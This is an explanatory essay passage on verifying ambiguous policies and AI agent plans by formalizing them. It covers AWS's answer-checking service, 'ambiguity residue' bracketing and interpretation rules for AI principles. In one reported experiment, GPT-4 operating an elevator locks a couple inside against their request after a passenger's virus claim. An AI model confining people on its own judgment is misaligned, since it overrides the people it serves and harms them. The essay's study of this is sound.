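Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's policies. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. An, Bayless and colleagues report further tests in a later version of the paper. The service first translates the policy into logical rules, which a person can review. Several language models then translate each question and answer. If the translations differ, the service returns two of them and a distinguishing case. Under the proposal, someone approving a plan would see the same kind of output.

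Requiring three translations to agree reduced the number of wrongly approved answers from 27 to 10 out of 558, but also reduced the share of valid answers that the service approved from 28 to 14.9 percent. An and colleagues emphasize a "soundness" of 99.4 percent, but this counts wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, so a service that approved nothing would score 100 percent.

Reviewers also checked the formal version of Ryanair's refund policy by hand and found several ambiguities. The policy offers a possible refund if a flight is "delayed by at least 5 hours", but it is unclear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. The review took several person-hours. Afterwards the service approved 20 of 44 valid answers instead of 11, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The reviewers had already run some of these test questions while revising the rules, so the improvement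 may look larger than it would on new questions.

As with the dialysis machine's bypass, some translations differed only because the formal rules contained variables with overlapping meanings.

A policy can also be ambiguous when all the translations of an answer agree. In an invented example from the paper, a chatbot tells a senior that her $35.40 is not enough to enter a park. An and colleagues show that it is enough if she pays partly with discounted credits. Her admission fee is then $38.125, but she spends only $32.125 before tax. The policy adds a 10 percent tax to "the final expense":

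| What the tax applies to | Total cost | Can she enter? |
|---|---|---|
| The money she spends | $35.34 | yes |
| The admission fee | $35.94 | no |

An and colleagues use the first reading without mentioning the second, under which the chatbot was right. Their three models translated the chatbot's answer identically, but the comparison did not cover the tax rule. To find ambiguity in a policy or plan, the models have to translate the policy or plan itself several times, not just answers about it.

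AWS's coding tool Kiro checks software requirements for ambiguity. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* traces many bugs to a sentence that meant one thing to its writer and another to the person who implemented it. According to Built In's *How Neurosymbolic AI Keeps AI Coding Agents Honest*, the tool treats different formalizations of the same sentence as a sign of ambiguity and locates the unclear part before an agent writes any code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a language model first rewrites vague requests as testable criteria. That rewrite could settle an ambiguity, so the user should check it against the original request.

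### Bracketing an unclear text

An agent may be able to start work before anyone has resolved every ambiguity. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, look for two formulas that bracket the meaning of a text:

- A *sufficient* formula allows only cases that the text allows, so it is safe to enforce.
- A *necessary* formula allows every case that the text allows, so anything it forbids is certainly forbidden.

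The cases between them form what Acar and Goldweber call the ambiguity residue:

```
residue = necessary AND NOT sufficient
```

For the account plan, satisfying version B is sufficient for deletion and satisfying version A is necessary, provided that the intended meaning is one of the two or a mixture of them. The company can delete Carla's account, because every version allows it, and must keep any account that version A would keep. Ana's and Ben's accounts are in the residue, where the versions disagree, so the agent should leave them alone until someone decides.

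One of Acar and Goldweber's examples is a rule that all "methods" of a web service, meaning the kinds of request it accepts, must have logging turned on. The rule is unclear about whether a service with no methods complies. Of ten translations by a language model, seven accepted such a service and three rejected it. The most common version, shared by four translations, accepted it, so a majority vote would choose that version. But AWS treats such a service as a violation. The residue consists of exactly the services with no methods, so a reviewer knows to ask whether they comply.

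To find the bracket, a solver first arranges the translations from strictest to most permissive. A language model then starts from a strict version and moves to looser ones, judging at each step whether the extra cases allowed still fit the text. In the account plan, the step from B to A adds users like Ana and Ben. If the model wrongly rejects that step, the company keeps some accounts it could have deleted, but if the model wrongly accepts it, Ana loses her photos. The method is therefore safe as long as the model never accepts a step it should reject.

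Acar and Goldweber tested this on 64 AWS security and safety requirements. For 44 of them, all the translations were equivalent. For the other 20, the method selected only formulas that an expert judged safe, while a majority vote selected an unsafe one in five cases. When the same model evaluated each formula as a whole instead of step by step, it selected an unsafe formula in five cases and rejected every formula in six.

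In a larger test with 152 statements, a partial audit found three unsafe choices. There may have been more, because the same language model wrote the translations, judged the steps and picked cases for the audit. Acar and Goldweber have not yet tested whether people can resolve an ambiguity when shown the residue as a question.

### Rules that AI systems have to follow

An agent's standing instructions can be as ambiguous as its plans. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, told GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, to let them come to harm. A passenger told GPT-4 that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to protect them. It later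 let them out, on the grounds that keeping them longer could do more harm than good.

Writing the First Law as a formula shows that the result depends on what counts as harm. If confinement counts, GPT-4 breaks the law whether it opens the doors or keeps them shut. If only infection counts, the law requires GPT-4 to keep them shut. Someone who saw both results in advance could have added a rule about confining people.

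Some companies use similar principles to train their models. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. As He, Nadeem and colleagues point out, some of these principles are very vague, such as the instruction to choose the "most acceptable" answer, and others conflict.

Researchers tested two remedies for ambiguous rules on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations: rewriting the rules, and adding instructions on how to interpret them, much like the principles courts follow for reading statutes. With either remedy, a panel of interpreters agreed more often on whether an answer followed the rules. However, a rewritten rule can produce agreement and still lose part of its original meaning, as some of the dialysis requirements did.

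Interpretation instructions could also help with plans. A company could tell both the evaluator and the executor that every deadline runs from the day a message arrives, which would settle Ben's case in every future plan.

### Steps that the plan leaves out

Nothing in the account plan requires the email to mention the deadline. Carla could receive an email about new features and lose her photos a month later. Comparing translations will not reveal this omission, because the plan has no sentence about warning her.

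The best available response is to check the plan against separately written rules. *Soteria*'s verifier caught the missing check for flights already taken because the airline had a rule about it. The photo company could similarly require a warning before every deletion and forbid its agents to delete accounts involved in a lawsuit.

Such a check catches only the omissions that somebody wrote a rule about, and the translation can miss some of those rules. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns policy documents into rules for testing AI systems. In a sample from the EU's AI Act, it found on average only 11 of the 20 passages where people had identified rules.

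The system also merged two duties as duplicates. One requires AI providers to verify that they could not detect bias without using sensitive personal data. The other requires their records to state why they needed that data. A provider that records a reason without verifying it meets only the second duty, so merging the two loses a requirement.

Reviewers can also catch omissions by following one user through the whole plan. A reviewer who reads that Carla receives an email on March 2 and loses her account in April will probably ask what is in the email.

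### Goals that stay vague

Suppose the plan instead required the agent to delete accounts that "no longer matter to their owners". One translation might test for a year without logins, and another for fewer than ten photos. Neither rule is an interpretation of the phrase, so a reviewer who picked one would be making a new policy.

Datla and colleagues had a language model mark whether each rule it extracted could be tested objectively. The model marked 86 percent of the rules from a US health privacy regulation as testable, but only a third of those from the AI Act. If the steps of a plan were labeled in a similar way, a reviewer could see which ones still need human judgment.

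She may still be able to settle the clear cases. The agent can delete an empty account that nobody has opened for ten years, but it must keep one with photos from last week. It can refer everything in between to a person. This resembles bracketing, although the boundary may move as people decide more cases.

### Assumptions that the translators share

Dora is another of the company's inactive users. She gets the email on March 2, logs in on March 10 and uploads photos every day from then on, but never replies. Versions A and B both delete her account in April, because both check only for activity before the mailing. This follows the plan's wording, but the company is unlikely to want it. Since both versions give the same result for Dora, comparing them does not reveal the problem.

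Brunello and colleagues give three formulas for "Every student passed some exam" to show that correct translations can have different vocabularies. One formula treats passing an exam as a single property of a student, another connects students to exams, and the third includes grades. All three allow each student to have passed a different exam. The sentence can also mean that there is one exam that every student passed, but comparing these three formulas would not reveal that reading.

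The translators are especially likely to share the planner's assumptions if they are the same model or can see its reasoning. If the planner noted earlier that "inactive" means no logins, every translation may use that definition, even though the executor will receive only the final sentence. The translators should therefore have the same information as the executor. Using different models and different formal languages may also help, as Dai and colleagues found with programming tasks.

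The company can also write down results that it would never accept, such as deleting an account that someone used in the past week, and have the solver look for them in each version. This check works whether or not the translators agree, and it would find Dora's case.

### Keeping the number of questions manageable

A reviewer who faces hundreds of distinguishing cases may start approving them without thinking. The number of cases depends partly on how the company asks for the translations. In Acar and Goldweber's first test, the translations differed for 20 of 64 requirements. When they asked a model for ten *distinct* translations, the versions differed for 152 of 176 statements. The two rates are not directly comparable because the statements were different, but a model that has to produce different versions will probably invent some that nobody would seriously propose.

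Filtering out poor translations can reduce the number of questions a user has to answer. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a tool that translates descriptions of how software should behave into formal assertions. After discarding poor translations, the tool asks the user a question only if two good ones remain and the software satisfies one but not the other. The question describes a case where the two translations differ. In the main test, the tool needed to ask in only 9 of 416 tasks.

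The low number comes partly from the design. If the software satisfies two different readings, the tool chooses one without asking. The descriptions were also probably clearer than most people's instructions, because a language model wrote them from existing formulas. The "user" was a program that already had the correct formula, so the test does not show how well people would answer the tool's questions.

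Checking for translation errors first would also spare the reviewer some questions. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into English and then into a formula again. If the two formulas differ, their method looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it.

The form of the question also matters. Many tools ask people to label examples one by one, which is a common source of mistakes. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that instead lets users choose from a short list of possible behaviors. It identified the intended program more reliably than existing methods. The photo company could ask whether the 30 days start when it sends the email, when the email arrives or when the user opens it, and one answer would settle every case like Ben's.

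Companies also have an advantage over legislatures in that they can often run each version of a plan on their actual records before approving it. If 3,000 users have automatic backups but no recent logins, the reviewer knows Ana's case is important, and if there are no such users, nobody needs to decide it. Cases like Ben's are harder to count in advance, since nobody knows on March 2 who will reply on April 3.

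The agent can postpone questions like Ben's by keeping the account until a real case comes up, because keeping an account a little longer does little harm. But if the plan were to lock accounts with stolen passwords unless their owners replied within 30 days, waiting could give a thief more time, and acting early could lock out the owner. Before the agent sent the first email, someone would have to decide when the 30 days start.
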